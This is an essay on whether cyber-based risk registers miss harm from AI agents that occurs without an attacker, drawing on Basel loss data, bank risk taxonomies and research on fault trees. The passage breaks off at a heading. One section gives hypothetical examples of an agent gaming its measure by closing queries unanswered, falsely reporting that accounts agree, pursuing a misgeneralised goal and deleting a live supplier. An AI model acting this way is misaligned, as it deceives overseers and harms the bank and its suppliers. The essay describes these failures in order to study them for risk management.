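# Do cybersecurity-based risk registers overlook behavioural failures of AI agents?

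## Risk registers, cyber risk and how AI agents can misbehave

A risk register is an organisation's list of the risks it faces. Each entry usually has a category, an owner, some controls and a measure of whether the risk is growing. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools over many steps with limited human direction. It may read e-mail, query a database, change a record or send money. Many organisations that use agents enter them under cyber risk, next to hacking and stolen data. This makes sense because an agent is software with an account and permissions, and outsiders can attack it. But an agent can also cause harm without an attacker. It can pursue the wrong goal, mislead the people it works for, or take a damaging step that its permissions allow. Whether a register built around cyber risk overlooks such harm depends partly on definitions and partly on how people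 and firms treat what their lists leave out.

### One row in a register

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), describes how an enterprise combines the risk registers of individual systems and departments and ranks the risks to produce a risk profile. Senior leaders use this profile to decide which risks to address, where to put resources and who will own each risk. The guide adopts the US Office of Management and Budget's definition of the profile as "a prioritized inventory of the most significant risks", as opposed to a complete inventory. A risk that looks small in a system's or department's register may therefore never reach senior leaders.

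Take a bank that gives an AI agent the job of matching suppliers' invoices to orders and releasing the payments. The bank and its row are invented:

| Risk | Category | Owner | Controls | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payments agent makes or changes payments wrongly | Cyber risk | Chief information security officer | Account with limited permissions; list of permitted tools; activity logs | Unauthorised access incidents per quarter |

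The entry in the second column affects who handles a failure, whether it is counted and which controls the bank buys. Suppose the agent pays a supplier twice. A clerk in accounts finds the second payment, checks the register for whom to tell and finds the security chief, whose staff may well reply that nobody broke in. The quarterly count stays at zero because the agent used an account the bank had given it. When the bank next spends money on this risk, it will probably buy tighter permissions and better logs, since those are the controls already in the row and the ones the risk's owner understands.

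The bank could have chosen operational risk instead, which bank rules define as the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. (The Basel banking rules divide these losses into seven event types.) The head of payments would then own the row. A second person might approve payments above some amount, staff would reconcile the accounts daily, and the measure would be the value of wrong payments. Under model risk, the risk of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs, the people who test the bank's models would be responsible. Under conduct risk, the risk of harm from how a firm or its staff treat customers and markets, the compliance department would get involved if the agent delayed customers' refunds.

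A set of categories like these, called a taxonomy, doesn't prevent a bank from using two categories for one agent or adding a daily reconciliation to a cyber row. The federal guidance that Quinn and colleagues quote asks agencies to look at their risks as one connected portfolio and warns against handling them separately. The category is therefore only a default, and its practical effect depends on how often people depart from it.

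In *AI Agents in the Cloud*, Rozen (2026) gives an unusually explicit published example of the default cyber approach. Rozen heads ARMO, which sells security software for AI systems, and the advice leads towards its product. The sample register row gives a risk medium likelihood and high impact, and lists a service account with limited permissions as the control. Rozen argues that such a row goes out of date within weeks, once engineers connect a new tool or upgrade the model. The advice is to build the register around what the agent can reach rather than what it does, which varies from run to run. The register would then cover the agent's identity and permissions, its data, its tools, and the model with its output channels. The security chief or the head of AI governance would own it.

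There is a good argument for this, since nobody can list every odd thing an agent might do. A bank can list the accounts it holds, and capping what those accounts can do limits the damage whatever the cause. The weakness is in the scoring. Rozen computes likelihood by multiplying the agent's exposure to outside data, its autonomy and the gap in the monitoring of its behaviour. Exposure takes the place of the attacker, and it is lowest for an agent on a closed network. A payments agent on such a network can still pay the same invoice twice, yet its low exposure lowers the whole score.

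One of the three monthly indicators Rozen proposes, the share of runs that depart from the agent's usual pattern, does concern behaviour. It could catch a sudden change even without an attacker, but it would probably miss a fault present from the first day, because that fault would be part of the usual pattern.

### Cyber risk in a narrow and a broad sense

Which risks a cyber category can cover depends on how broadly "cyber" is defined. Cyber risk in the narrow sense always involves an attacker, while the broad sense includes any risk of harm through loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of information systems, whatever the cause.

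The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defines cyber risk broadly. Its *Cyber Lexicon* (2023) defines it as the combination of the probability of cyber incidents and their impact. A cyber incident is an event that harms the security of an information system or its information, "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". Some of the people the FSB consulted wanted to limit the term "cyber incident" to malicious acts, but the FSB kept it broad because most financial authorities already used it that way.

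A cyber category therefore doesn't exclude accidents by definition. If the payments agent overwrites a supplier's bank details with wrong ones, the bank has had a cyber incident even without an attacker, because the FSB defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. The double payment is harder to classify, because the ledger shows both payments correctly, the system stays up and no data leaks. It could still count on a generous reading, since under the lexicon reliability "can also be involved" in cyber security. The lexicon's definition of insider threat is also broad. It covers any trusted entity that could use its access or knowledge to harm an organisation's assets, and doesn't limit "entity" to people.

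In practice, cyber risk may be treated more narrowly than its dictionary definition allows. Quinn and colleagues open by noting that attacks are becoming more frequent, creative and severe. Their method for identifying cyber risks starts with an inventory of assets, then covers threats, exploitable or susceptible conditions, and finally consequences. Someone who follows those steps for the payments agent will think of an intruder fairly early but may never consider the double payment, even though the method doesn't rule it out.

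### Failures without an attacker

A behavioural failure is harm or near-harm that comes from what the AI system itself does and that no attacker caused. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent obeys it, that is an attack, even though the agent made the payment. People can still be at fault for a behavioural failure, for example by writing a careless instruction or granting a permission that the job did not need.

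Four kinds of behavioural failure have names, and each could occur in the payments office. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Suppose the bank trains its agent on a year of invoices in which the largest also happened to be the most urgent, and the agent learns to pay the largest first. The bank then hires a building contractor whose large invoices can wait. The agent still matches and pays invoices accurately, but it pays the contractor first and the small suppliers late.

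Reward hacking means a system scores well on its measure of success in a way its designers did not intend. If the bank judges the agent by how many payment queries it closes, the agent may close them without answering them.

A system behaves deceptively when it gives people a false picture of what it did or why, in a way that serves its task or goal. For example, an agent that cannot match forty payments at the end of the month might report that all the accounts agree, so that the job counts as done. A wrong total caused by a misread digit would be an ordinary error. The definition leaves open whether the agent has anything like a human intention to deceive.

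An unsafe agent action is a harmful step that an agent takes using access it was given. For example, a clerk at a bank asks an agent to remove duplicate suppliers from a list, and the agent deletes a supplier that the bank still uses. The bank had given the agent permission to delete.

The four kinds of misbehaviour can overlap. An agent that closes queries without answering them and then reports that it answered them has misbehaved in two of these ways, but a register that allows one category per event will record only one.

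### Four senses of "overlook"

The claim that a register overlooks a failure can mean several things, and they call for different repairs.

- No category fits. The agent's month-end report was false, but no money went missing and no intruder got in, so staff find no heading for the event and do not enter it.
- No owner sees the whole. The security team has the agent's logs, the payments team has the late invoices and the complaints desk has the suppliers' letters. Each holds a piece that looks minor.
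- The measure records only realised losses. The agent sends a large sum to the wrong account and the receiving bank returns it the same day. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused a loss but did not, and the loss column shows zero.
- The event is recorded but the wrong cause is fixed. The bank logs the unanswered queries as an access fault and trims the agent's permissions, and it goes on judging the agent by the number of queries it closes.

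Adding a category for AI behaviour would fix the first of these faults. It might do very little for the others, which can occur even in a register with excellent categories.

### Whether a list hides what it leaves out

Readers of a risk register know, if asked, that it is incomplete, but they may not allow for what is missing. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in an experiment published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, that showed why a car might not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the experiment's instructions and figures.

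One group of 93 college students saw the full tree, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw trees that were each missing three of the six main branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed because the car would not start were delayed by the problems in each branch. The experimenters told all the groups that the tree had a branch for other problems because the main branches probably did not cover every possibility.

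Students with the full tree attributed 19.5 per cent of failures to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to other problems. If the first three branches are removed, their shares should move to "other", raising it to 46.8 per cent, but it rose only to 14.0. The rest went to the remaining branches, with the battery's share rising from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent and the fuel system's from 19.3 to 30.9.

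The researchers then repeated the task with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

| Who saw the shortened list | Branches cut | "Other" on the full list | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

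Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little too strong. The mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the share that should have gone to "other", against 16 per cent for students with the same three branches cut. But with 13 mechanics on the full list and 16 on the short one, the difference could easily be chance. A second study repeated the main result and also found that people with a shortened tree judged it less likely that the car would fail to start at all, which matters for anyone who reads a risk profile from the top.

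A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found the same pattern. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

Why it happens is less settled. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a branch they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story to test credibility, and separately watched people think up causes and sort them. They found that availability was the widespread problem and that ambiguity sometimes added to it.

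The two mechanisms affect a register differently. With availability, a bank whose register has no row for false reports by its AI agent will tend not to think of them. With ambiguity, someone would notice a false report but file it under cyber risk because that is the nearest row. The register would look better because the event is recorded, but the security team would work on the wrong cause.

Slovic and colleagues also cite an older finding about availability by the geographer Robert Kates, that managers on flood plains treated the floods they had recently lived through as roughly the largest loss they needed to worry about. A register that counts only realised losses encourages people to judge future losses the same way.

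Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, gives the effect a general form. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that a more explicit description of the same event gets a higher probability. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, sets out the formula. If A is the possibility in focus and Ā is everything else, then

P(A, Ā) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(Ā))

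where s is the support a person finds for each description. With made-up numbers: if the listed risks have a support of 8 and "other" has 2, then "other" gets 20 per cent. If someone spells out what "other" might contain and its support doubles to 4, it gets 33 per cent. The world has not changed in between.

Hill tested this on 32 men with experience of planning searches for lost people. Planners divide a search area into segments and assign a probability to each, and to "the rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. According to Hill, long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person has left the search area and the planners are slow to extend it. Each planner first estimated these probabilities for a fictional missing deer hunter. Half of them then went through five ways the hunter could have left the area, and their average estimate for the rest of the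 world rose from 19 to 22 per cent. The other half went through five segments inside the area, and their average fell from 16 to 14 per cent.

Those shifts are small, and the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = .038). Only 11 of the 32 raised their estimate after spelling out the possibilities. Experience did not protect them, as eight of the 11 came from the more experienced half, though that difference was not significant. The psychologist Gary Klein has argued that such biases shrink or vanish when experts work in natural settings. Hill replies that a planning team putting numbers on a map is doing something close to the experimental task, whether or not Klein is right about a fire commander at a fire. Filling in a register is surely closer to the planning meeting. However, Hill's planners did the task at a conference booth, when no hunter was actually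 missing.

The same research suggests that a longer list can also inflate estimates. When the planners gave each of the five ways out a separate probability, the total averaged 72 per cent, although they had just put the whole possibility at 19 per cent. Hill cites physicians whose probabilities for one patient's possible outcomes added up to 164 per cent on average. Slovic and colleagues similarly argue that public discussion of a remote hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence indicates. A bank that adds five rows on AI misbehaviour may therefore overestimate that risk and divert money from other risks to address it.

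That also affects how to read the car experiment, where "should have been" means "would have agreed with the students who saw the full tree". Nobody checked either set of estimates against real breakdowns, and the full tree may have led its readers to exaggerate causes such as mischief. The experiment shows that the list changed the students' judgement, but not which list led to better judgement.

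A bank differs even more from a student with a diagram. The students answered once and got no feedback, whereas a bank regularly hears from customers who complain and auditors who ask questions, and finds accounts that fail to balance. Any of these can reveal a risk that nobody had listed. A bank also has staff whose job is to look for gaps. But a manager who reports a risk outside the usual categories may have to find an owner and a budget for it, while the students had nothing to lose by remembering a missing cause such as the ignition. The students also had a line for "other" and a warning that the list was incomplete, and a register may have neither.

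Slovic and colleagues give some cases from engineering organisations. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Both cases involved teams of experts with elaborate methods, but Slovic and colleagues chose them because something went wrong, and present them as anecdotes. A fairer test would need organisations that sorted their losses into fixed categories year after year and recorded successes as well as failures, and banks come closest to doing this.

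## The Basel table of operational losses

In the early 2000s, banks in many countries began to sort their operational losses into the same categories, because regulators wanted them to hold capital against those losses. The rules came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors. The Committee cannot make law, but national authorities usually adopt its rules. Its table of seven event types shows how a fixed list works when firms use it for years.

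### How a leftover became a category

The Basel Committee's first capital accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets as a cushion against unexpected losses. The weights dealt with credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. From 1996, banks could also use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against market risk, the risk that prices move against them. Fraud, lawsuits, computer failures and clerical mistakes fell into neither category. *The Invention of Operational Risk* (Power, 2003) describes how "operational risk" began as a name for the risks left over after credit and market risk.

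According to Power, the Committee was already reviewing its 1988 rules when the trader Nick Leeson's hidden, unauthorised trades destroyed the British bank Barings in 1995. The usual account credits the change to that collapse, but Power thinks regulators used Barings, along with a similar scandal at the Japanese bank Daiwa, as an example in a discussion that was already well under way. Once the category existed, people could go back and describe Barings as a case of operational risk. Power found that only two of ten large banks had mentioned operational risk in their annual reports before 1998. This fits the argument, though the sample is small and Power calls it unsystematic.

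The new label of operational loss led people to see the Barings case as a failure of internal control, which senior managers had to answer for. Leeson lost the money on the markets, so one could also call it a market loss, or simply the work of a dishonest employee. Power also remarks that Barings could not have recognised its own weak controls as anomalies beforehand. If so, the lack of a category may have contributed to the collapse. But Power makes this point in a single sentence and gives no evidence from inside the bank.

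*PRIMER*, Gulija's short history of the rules, dates the Committee's first guidance on operational risk to 1998 and the final framework, Basel II, to 2004. Basel II required every bank to hold a minimum of capital for operational risk, as well as for credit and market risk. According to Cech's *Event horizon*, the event types originated with a special task force of a banking industry working group, which published its recommendations in May 2001.

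The urgency was partly financial. The Committee first proposed a new charge of about 20 per cent of a bank's minimum capital, then lowered it to 12 per cent after negotiations with the industry. The economist Charles Goodhart, whom Power quotes, suspected that the charge was partly a smokescreen. Better models were about to reduce the capital that banks held against their other risks, and a charge for operational risk would make up the difference. Whether or not Goodhart was right, the designers of the table needed categories that would help them calculate capital, and they had less reason to ask whether the same categories would help a manager prevent the next loss.

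### The definition and the seven event types

Basel II defines operational risk by four causes of loss: processes, people, systems and external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes reputational risk and strategic risk, such as a bad decision to enter a market. A 2001 draft covered "direct or indirect loss", but the word "indirect" was later removed. Power explains the exclusions partly by who can reasonably take the blame. A specialist in information security cannot answer for poor marketing or a change in the tax law, so a definition that covered them would have had no obvious owner below the chief executive.

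The definition lists causes, but the table sorts losses by event, meaning what happened. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* sets out the seven event types and the second level below them:

| Event type | What it covers | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts intended to defraud, or to get round the law or company policy, with at least one insider involved | Unauthorised activity; theft and fraud |
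| External fraud | Acts by a third party intended to defraud or to get round the law | Theft and fraud; systems security |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law; injury claims; discrimination | Employee relations; safe environment; diversity and discrimination |
| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failure to meet an obligation to clients; faults in a product's nature or design | Suitability, disclosure and fiduciary; improper business or market practices; product flaws; selection, sponsorship and exposure; advisory activities |
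| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters and other events | Disasters and other events |
| Business disruption and system failures | Interrupted business, failed systems | Systems |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing of transactions; disputes with trading partners and vendors | Transaction capture, execution and maintenance; monitoring and reporting; customer intake and documentation; customer account management; trade counterparties; vendors and suppliers |

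A third level gives examples such as cheque fraud and slippery floors. Trades like Jérôme Kerviel's at Société Générale, which came to light in 2008, would fall under unauthorised activity.

Some losses are easy to classify. Suppose a customer deposits a forged cheque for €25,000, withdraws the money and disappears. The customer meant to defraud the bank, so the loss is either internal or external fraud, and it is external because no employee took part. At the second level it falls under theft and fraud, which includes forgery as an example.

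Suppose a clerk types an extra zero and pays a supplier €250,000 instead of €25,000, and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the difference. Nobody meant any harm, so it isn't fraud. The bank broke no obligation to a client, and its computers worked. The loss therefore belongs under execution, delivery and process management, and at the second level under transaction capture, where the examples include data entry errors. If an AI agent pays an invoice twice and the bank cannot recover the money, that loss belongs there too, because the examples also include "model / system misoperation". The table, which bankers drafted in 2001, can therefore classify losses from software that does the wrong thing without any attacker.

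A faulty mortgage program is harder to classify. Say it calculates interest with the wrong formula, overcharges customers for two years and costs the bank €4 million in refunds. There are at least three places to put the loss:

- Clients, products and business practices has a second-level category for product flaws, with "model errors" as an example. This fits if the formula was wrong from the start.
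- Execution has "model / system misoperation", which fits if the formula was right but staff ran it with the wrong settings.
- Business disruption and system failures lists "software". This seems the weakest choice, because nothing stopped working.

If a manager noticed the error in the first year and kept quiet to protect a bonus, the loss could also count as internal fraud, which covers acts intended to get round the law or company policy. The bank may not discover this until long after it has filed the loss. The category it chooses can determine whether the problem goes to the people who design mortgages, the back office or the IT department. The bank's model specialists may hear of it separately, because American supervisors cover model risk in its own guidance.

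Moosa (2007), in *The Taxonomy of Operational Risk*, sees a general problem with the table. Managers need to know what causes losses to reduce them, but the table records events, and the links between causes, events and effects are complex. People also confuse the three. In the mortgage case, "software" is arguably a cause, while the overcharging is the event and the refunds are the effect.

### What the recording rules leave out

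Before a bank classifies an event, it has to decide whether to record it. The recording rules leave out some events that have exactly the same causes as recorded ones.

The simplest test for whether to record a loss is its size. ORX, an association that large financial firms set up in 2002 to share loss data anonymously, accepts losses of €20,000 or more. Banks choose their own thresholds for internal use. When the Basel Committee surveyed 119 banks in 2008, ten recorded every loss, 34 had a threshold below €1,000 and three had one of €20,000 or more. A threshold saves clerical work but can hide a fault that repeats. A program that loses €50 on each of ten thousand payments loses half a million euros in total, but each loss is far below the ORX minimum. A bank can link these losses with one reference number and report them as a single event if someone notices that they share a cause. Some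 banks in the 2008 survey instead added up their frequent small losses and entered the total as one record. The Committee's analysts removed those records because they did not represent individual events.

The bank must also have recorded the loss in its accounts. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) examines more than 700,000 losses that 74 large banks reported to ORX between 2002 and 2017. On average, a bank took 251 days to discover an event and another 184 to recognise the loss in its books, or 435 days in all. Internal fraud and improper business practices took longer to discover than other events, probably because insiders hide what they have done. Long court cases can then delay recognition of the loss. The loss figures a manager reads may therefore reflect problems that began more than a year earlier.

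Banks usually don't record events that cost them nothing. Suppose a trader means to sell a million shares and buys them by mistake. If the price falls before anyone notices, the bank records a loss. If the price rises, it makes an accidental profit, and if a colleague catches the order in time, it has a near miss. The trader made the same mistake each time, and a bank that wanted to prevent it would learn as much from the profit as from the loss. In a proposal for recording cyber losses, researchers led by Filippo Curti of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond list the exclusions as near misses, gains, temporary errors that a bank later corrects in full, and income that it failed to earn. Some practitioners took a broader view of operational risk. Moosa quotes a 2004 definition of an operational event that includes anything that "potentially could have caused" a material loss.

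Finally, an operational failure may be counted as a credit or market loss. If a borrower gets a mortgage with forged payslips and stops paying, the bank can record only an unpaid loan. Gulija notes that the boundary is uncertain because operational risk can affect any loan or trade. Moosa cites ten hedge funds that failed between 1994 and 2002 with total losses of $12.8 billion. Their problems included bad bets and high leverage, but also conflicts of interest and misreported performance. A research firm attributed 50 per cent of the failures mainly to operational risk and 38 per cent to investment risk, but another analyst could easily have divided them differently.

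Staff may also have reasons to prefer one label over another. Power points out that a department may want to hide an operational loss, or present it as a credit or market loss, if reporting it would raise the department's capital charge. In-house lawyers and personnel specialists don't have this worry and may be happy to report near misses, because these make their work look more important. Others may exaggerate a risk to get a bigger budget. Power takes these incentives from discussions among practitioners and does not measure how often anyone acted on them.

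There is a decent case for the narrow rules, because an auditor can check the amount of a booked loss, whereas the cost of a near miss is a guess. Banks that calculated their own capital charge also had to consider losses at other banks, the state of their own controls, and scenarios, which are descriptions of events that might happen. In the 2008 survey, 65 banks submitted 9,687 scenarios. At many banks, scenarios of more than €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about twenty to one. So these banks did consider disasters they had never experienced. They may still have thought mostly of events that fit the table's categories, as the students did with the shortened diagram of car faults, but we can't tell from the survey.

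### What 119 banks lost

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) is the fullest early account of the losses banks recorded under the table. The 119 participating banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. Only 1.6 per cent of the losses reached €20,000, but these accounted for 90 per cent of the total value. The 20 largest totalled €17.6 billion. Most of the data stop at the end of 2007 or in March 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis.

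For losses of €20,000 or more, the Committee converted each bank's figures to a yearly rate and added them up. That gave about 32,600 losses and €9.8 billion a year. Dividing the value by the number gives the average loss in the last column:

| Event type | Share of number | Share of value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 4.2% | 6.1% | €437,000 |
| External fraud | 26.3% | 8.0% | €91,000 |
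| Employment practices and workplace safety | 17.5% | 6.0% | €102,000 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 18.2% | 52.4% | €866,000 |
| Damage to physical assets | 1.2% | 1.4% | €350,000 |
| Business disruption and system failures | 2.0% | 1.2% | €184,000 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 30.6% | 24.9% | €244,000 |

Clients, products and business practices accounted for more than half the value of losses, but much of that came from a few banks. At the typical bank, errors in execution cost more than any other category. In corporate finance, about 100 business-practice losses a year made up over a quarter of the value of all operational losses. The Committee mentions a few very large ones from 2002, which arose from accounting fraud at corporate clients of North American banks. The banks filed these under business practices, so they don't appear in the two fraud rows.

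Some of the shares were very different in an earlier exercise, which covered 89 banks' losses in 2001. External fraud made up 44 per cent of the number of losses then, against 26 per cent in the later figures. The Committee suspects that this is partly because many banks had systems for recording fraud before they had any for other operational losses. Damage to physical assets fell from 29 per cent of the value of losses to 1.4 per cent, presumably because the attacks on the World Trade Center took place in 2001. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different thresholds and periods.

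### Losses that the table brought into view

The table let banks add up losses they already knew about, such as those from theft and clerical mistakes, and compare them with other banks'. The typical bank in the 2008 exercise had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more per year for every billion euros of assets. Japanese banks had far fewer, and banks in North America, Brazil and India had more. The size of the larger losses varied much less between regions than their frequency. Brazilian banks had an unusually high number of losses under employment practices because of lawsuits by employees, which a supervisor elsewhere might not have thought to look for.

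Frequent, fairly small frauds also became easier to see. External fraud in retail banking was the most common combination of event type and business line, with about 7,300 losses a year above the threshold, or more than a fifth of the total. Each cost €83,000 on average, which is trivial compared with a collapse like that of Barings. Power observes that regulators used rogue traders to dramatise operational risk, but banks came to focus more on such everyday losses, which add up.

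Power is uneasy about this because regulators created the category with rare catastrophes in mind, and any one bank has almost no data on such events. Banks can pool their loss data, as the ORX members do, but the pooled figures describe the industry more than the bank. They can also model the frequent losses, for which they have plenty of data, and Power finds some evidence that they did. Power thinks organisations tend to collect the data their existing systems can supply, even when they need something else. However, Power was writing in 2003, before the rules took effect, and relied mainly on policy papers and practitioners' articles. By 2008 the Committee was reporting considerable progress in how banks collected loss data.

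Having a category with many recorded losses did not keep losses down either. Aldasoro and colleagues found a surge in operational losses after the financial crisis, mostly from clients, products and business practices, with the mis-selling of mortgage-backed securities as a prime example. The category existed throughout, though much of the misconduct happened before the crisis and reached the accounts years later. Losses might have been even higher without the category, but there is no comparable group of banks that lacked it to test this.

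### Cyber losses, spread across the table

The Basel table spreads cyber losses across several categories. Hacking damage and theft of information by outsiders are listed under external fraud, while deliberate destruction of assets by an employee belongs under internal fraud. A software failure counts as business disruption, and a mistake that gives someone unapproved access to an account counts as execution. A breach of privacy might go under clients, products and business practices. A bank could therefore record every loss correctly and still have no total for cyber risk, and perhaps no one who saw all the losses together.

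Aldasoro and colleagues had this problem when they tried to estimate cyber losses from the ORX data, which contain no precise definition of a cyber event. They asked risk managers which second-level categories were likely to include cyber losses, and made a narrow and a broad selection. The narrow selection gave almost 14,000 events, about 2 per cent of the total. The broad one also included rogue trading, robbery and bad cheques, and could still miss cyber events recorded in other categories.

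Even in the narrow selection, most losses came from technology and infrastructure failures, such as power cuts, which Aldasoro and colleagues assume were typically not malicious. Damage from hacking appeared to be low. The narrow estimate is therefore a poor measure of the cost of cyber attacks.

They also estimated value-at-risk, a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely. With one statistical method, the cyber figure was between 0.25 and 0.65 per cent of the banks' gross income, depending on which categories they counted. A second method, better suited to rare and very large losses, gave about 4.2 per cent. The choice of method affected the estimate more than the choice of categories did, so better labels would have removed only some of the uncertainty.

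Researchers at the Federal Reserve and the University of Kansas have proposed a scheme for such labels. Curti, Gerlach and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Definition and Classification for Financial Risk Management*, note that nobody was collecting cyber losses in a consistent and comprehensive way, and that the total for American banks was still unknown. They treat cyber risk as a form of operational risk and keep the Basel event type, but add five other labels to each incident:

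- whether it was intentional;
- its consequence (business disruption, a breach of personal data, loss of other information, or theft of funds);
- whether it began inside or outside the firm;
- the method of attack;
- the asset through which it happened, such as a network or a piece of software.

Curti and colleagues test the scheme on well-known cases, which between them fall under four of the seven event types:

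| Incident | What happened | Basel event type |
|---|---|---|
| SunTrust, 2018 | A former employee of the American bank shared data on 1.5 million customers with a criminal | Internal fraud |
| Bangladesh's central bank, 2016 | Hackers used malware to transfer $101 million from its account in New York | External fraud |
| Google, 2017 | Attackers flooded its services with traffic | Business disruption and system failures |
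| Equifax, 2017 | Hackers got in through an unpatched flaw at the credit-reporting company and exposed 145.5 million people's data | Execution, delivery and process management |

All four were attacks. A bank that sorted its losses only by event type would have put them in four different rows, and perhaps sent them to four departments. The extra labels let it group them while keeping the Basel categories that its regulator requires.

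The Bangladesh case also shows how much the rule on realised losses can leave out. The hackers first requested $951 million, but $850 million of that was blocked because the requests looked suspicious, so the loss was $101 million. Under the proposal, only incidents that caused a financial loss would have a detailed record, although a simpler monthly return would also count attacks that caused none.

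The worked cases show that classification remains uncertain. Curti and colleagues give the Equifax breach the consequence "business disruption", which they define as applying only when there was no initial loss of data. They classify the theft of a laptop from a contractor to an Oregon health organisation as intentional and as external fraud. But they classify three breaches at a Texas cancer centre, involving another stolen laptop and two lost USB drives, together as unintentional and as an execution failure. Since the scheme's designers apply it inconsistently to a few well-known cases, busy bank employees will probably do no better.

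The scheme covers accidents, but in very little detail. Curti and colleagues include them deliberately, though they say many other collections of cyber data leave them out, and cite a British regulator's figure that human error caused about 90 per cent of data breaches in 2019. But the list of causes consists of ten methods of attack, plus "other" and "unknown", and the cause of an accident is recorded as "not applicable". The form has space for a written description and for the controls that failed, so details of an accident can still be recorded. However, anyone who counts incidents by cause will see attacks broken down by method and all accidents grouped together.

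### The categories that banks added

By 2018 most large firms had stopped relying on the Basel list alone. ORX's *Developing an industry risk taxonomy* reports a survey of 44 of the world's largest financial companies, 90 per cent of which used more than the Basel event types. Some had only added detail beneath the seven types. Others had rebuilt the top level, typically with twice as many categories as Basel. From more than 4,000 lines of the firms' own taxonomies, ORX compiled a common list of 15:

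- people, transaction processing, technology and business continuity;
- fraud, financial crime, and physical security and safety;
- information security (including cyber), data management, model and third party;
- conduct, legal, regulatory compliance, and financial reporting and tax.

Several of these had been lower down in the Basel table. Model errors were an example under product flaws, outsourcing was an example under vendors, and hacking was part of external fraud. At the top level, each could have its own line in a board report and, more easily, its own owner. ORX says the Basel types suited measuring financial losses for capital purposes, but firms now wanted to manage the risks and also consider harm to customers and reputation. In a 2019 announcement by Oliver Wyman, a consultancy that helped develop the taxonomy further, Luke Carrivick, then ORX's head of research, gave cyber as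 an example of a critical risk that a list of events fails to capture precisely.

ORX published the full version of its taxonomy in 2019. Carrivick, Bishop and colleagues describe building it by combining the working taxonomies of 60 large financial firms. It has 16 top-level categories, according to Financial IT's *ORX Launches World First Industry-wide Risk Indicator Library* (2023). ORX later added companion lists of causes and impacts, so a bank can record why something happened separately from what happened.

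This counts against the idea that a fixed list keeps its users from noticing what it leaves out. Banks noticed what the Basel table handled badly and added to it, which the students with the shortened car diagram had no chance to do. But the process was slow. About 14 years passed between Basel II and the survey, and ORX remarks that taxonomies are hard to change because firms build them into their software, committees and sometimes departments. The survey also covers only very large firms and doesn't date the new categories. If a bank added "conduct" after paying a huge fine, it learned of the problem from the fine and may have had little warning from the list.

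Categories can still overlap in a longer list. If a criminal steals a password and empties an account, the event could go under fraud or information security, and firms differed widely over how to classify conduct. Some had therefore begun to use flags, which a bank can attach to a loss in any category. ORX has since adopted flags in its shared loss data for climate, cyber, resilience and third-party risks. A bank would file the stolen password case as fraud, because that is what happened, and flag it as cyber.

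European regulators have taken up the same idea. In August 2025 the European Banking Authority published final draft standards for recording operational losses, which set out the event types, categories and attributes that banks in the European Union must use (EBA, 2025). One attribute is a cyber flag that does not depend on the event type, according to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy*. Experts who spoke to WatersTechnology for *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* thought such flags could also help banks track losses from AI. ORX had already added guidance on AI and machine learning to its own taxonomy in 2023. A flag for AI could group a double payment recorded under execution with a faulty product recorded under clients, whether or not an attacker was involved. It would still miss an agent's false report that cost the bank nothing, because a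 loss database would have no entry to flag.

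## Société Générale's unauthorised trading, 2008

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion to unauthorised trading, which the Basel table already listed under internal fraud. The trader, Jérôme Kerviel, was an employee with a valid login, and other departments had been asking about his trades for a year and a half. A missing category therefore can't explain why the bank failed to stop him.

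Much of what we know about events inside the bank comes from *Mission Green* (2008), a report by its own General Inspection department. The inspectors had access to trading records, e-mails and recorded telephone calls, but they worked for the bank and could not question Kerviel's former manager, who had left.

### How Kerviel built and hid the positions

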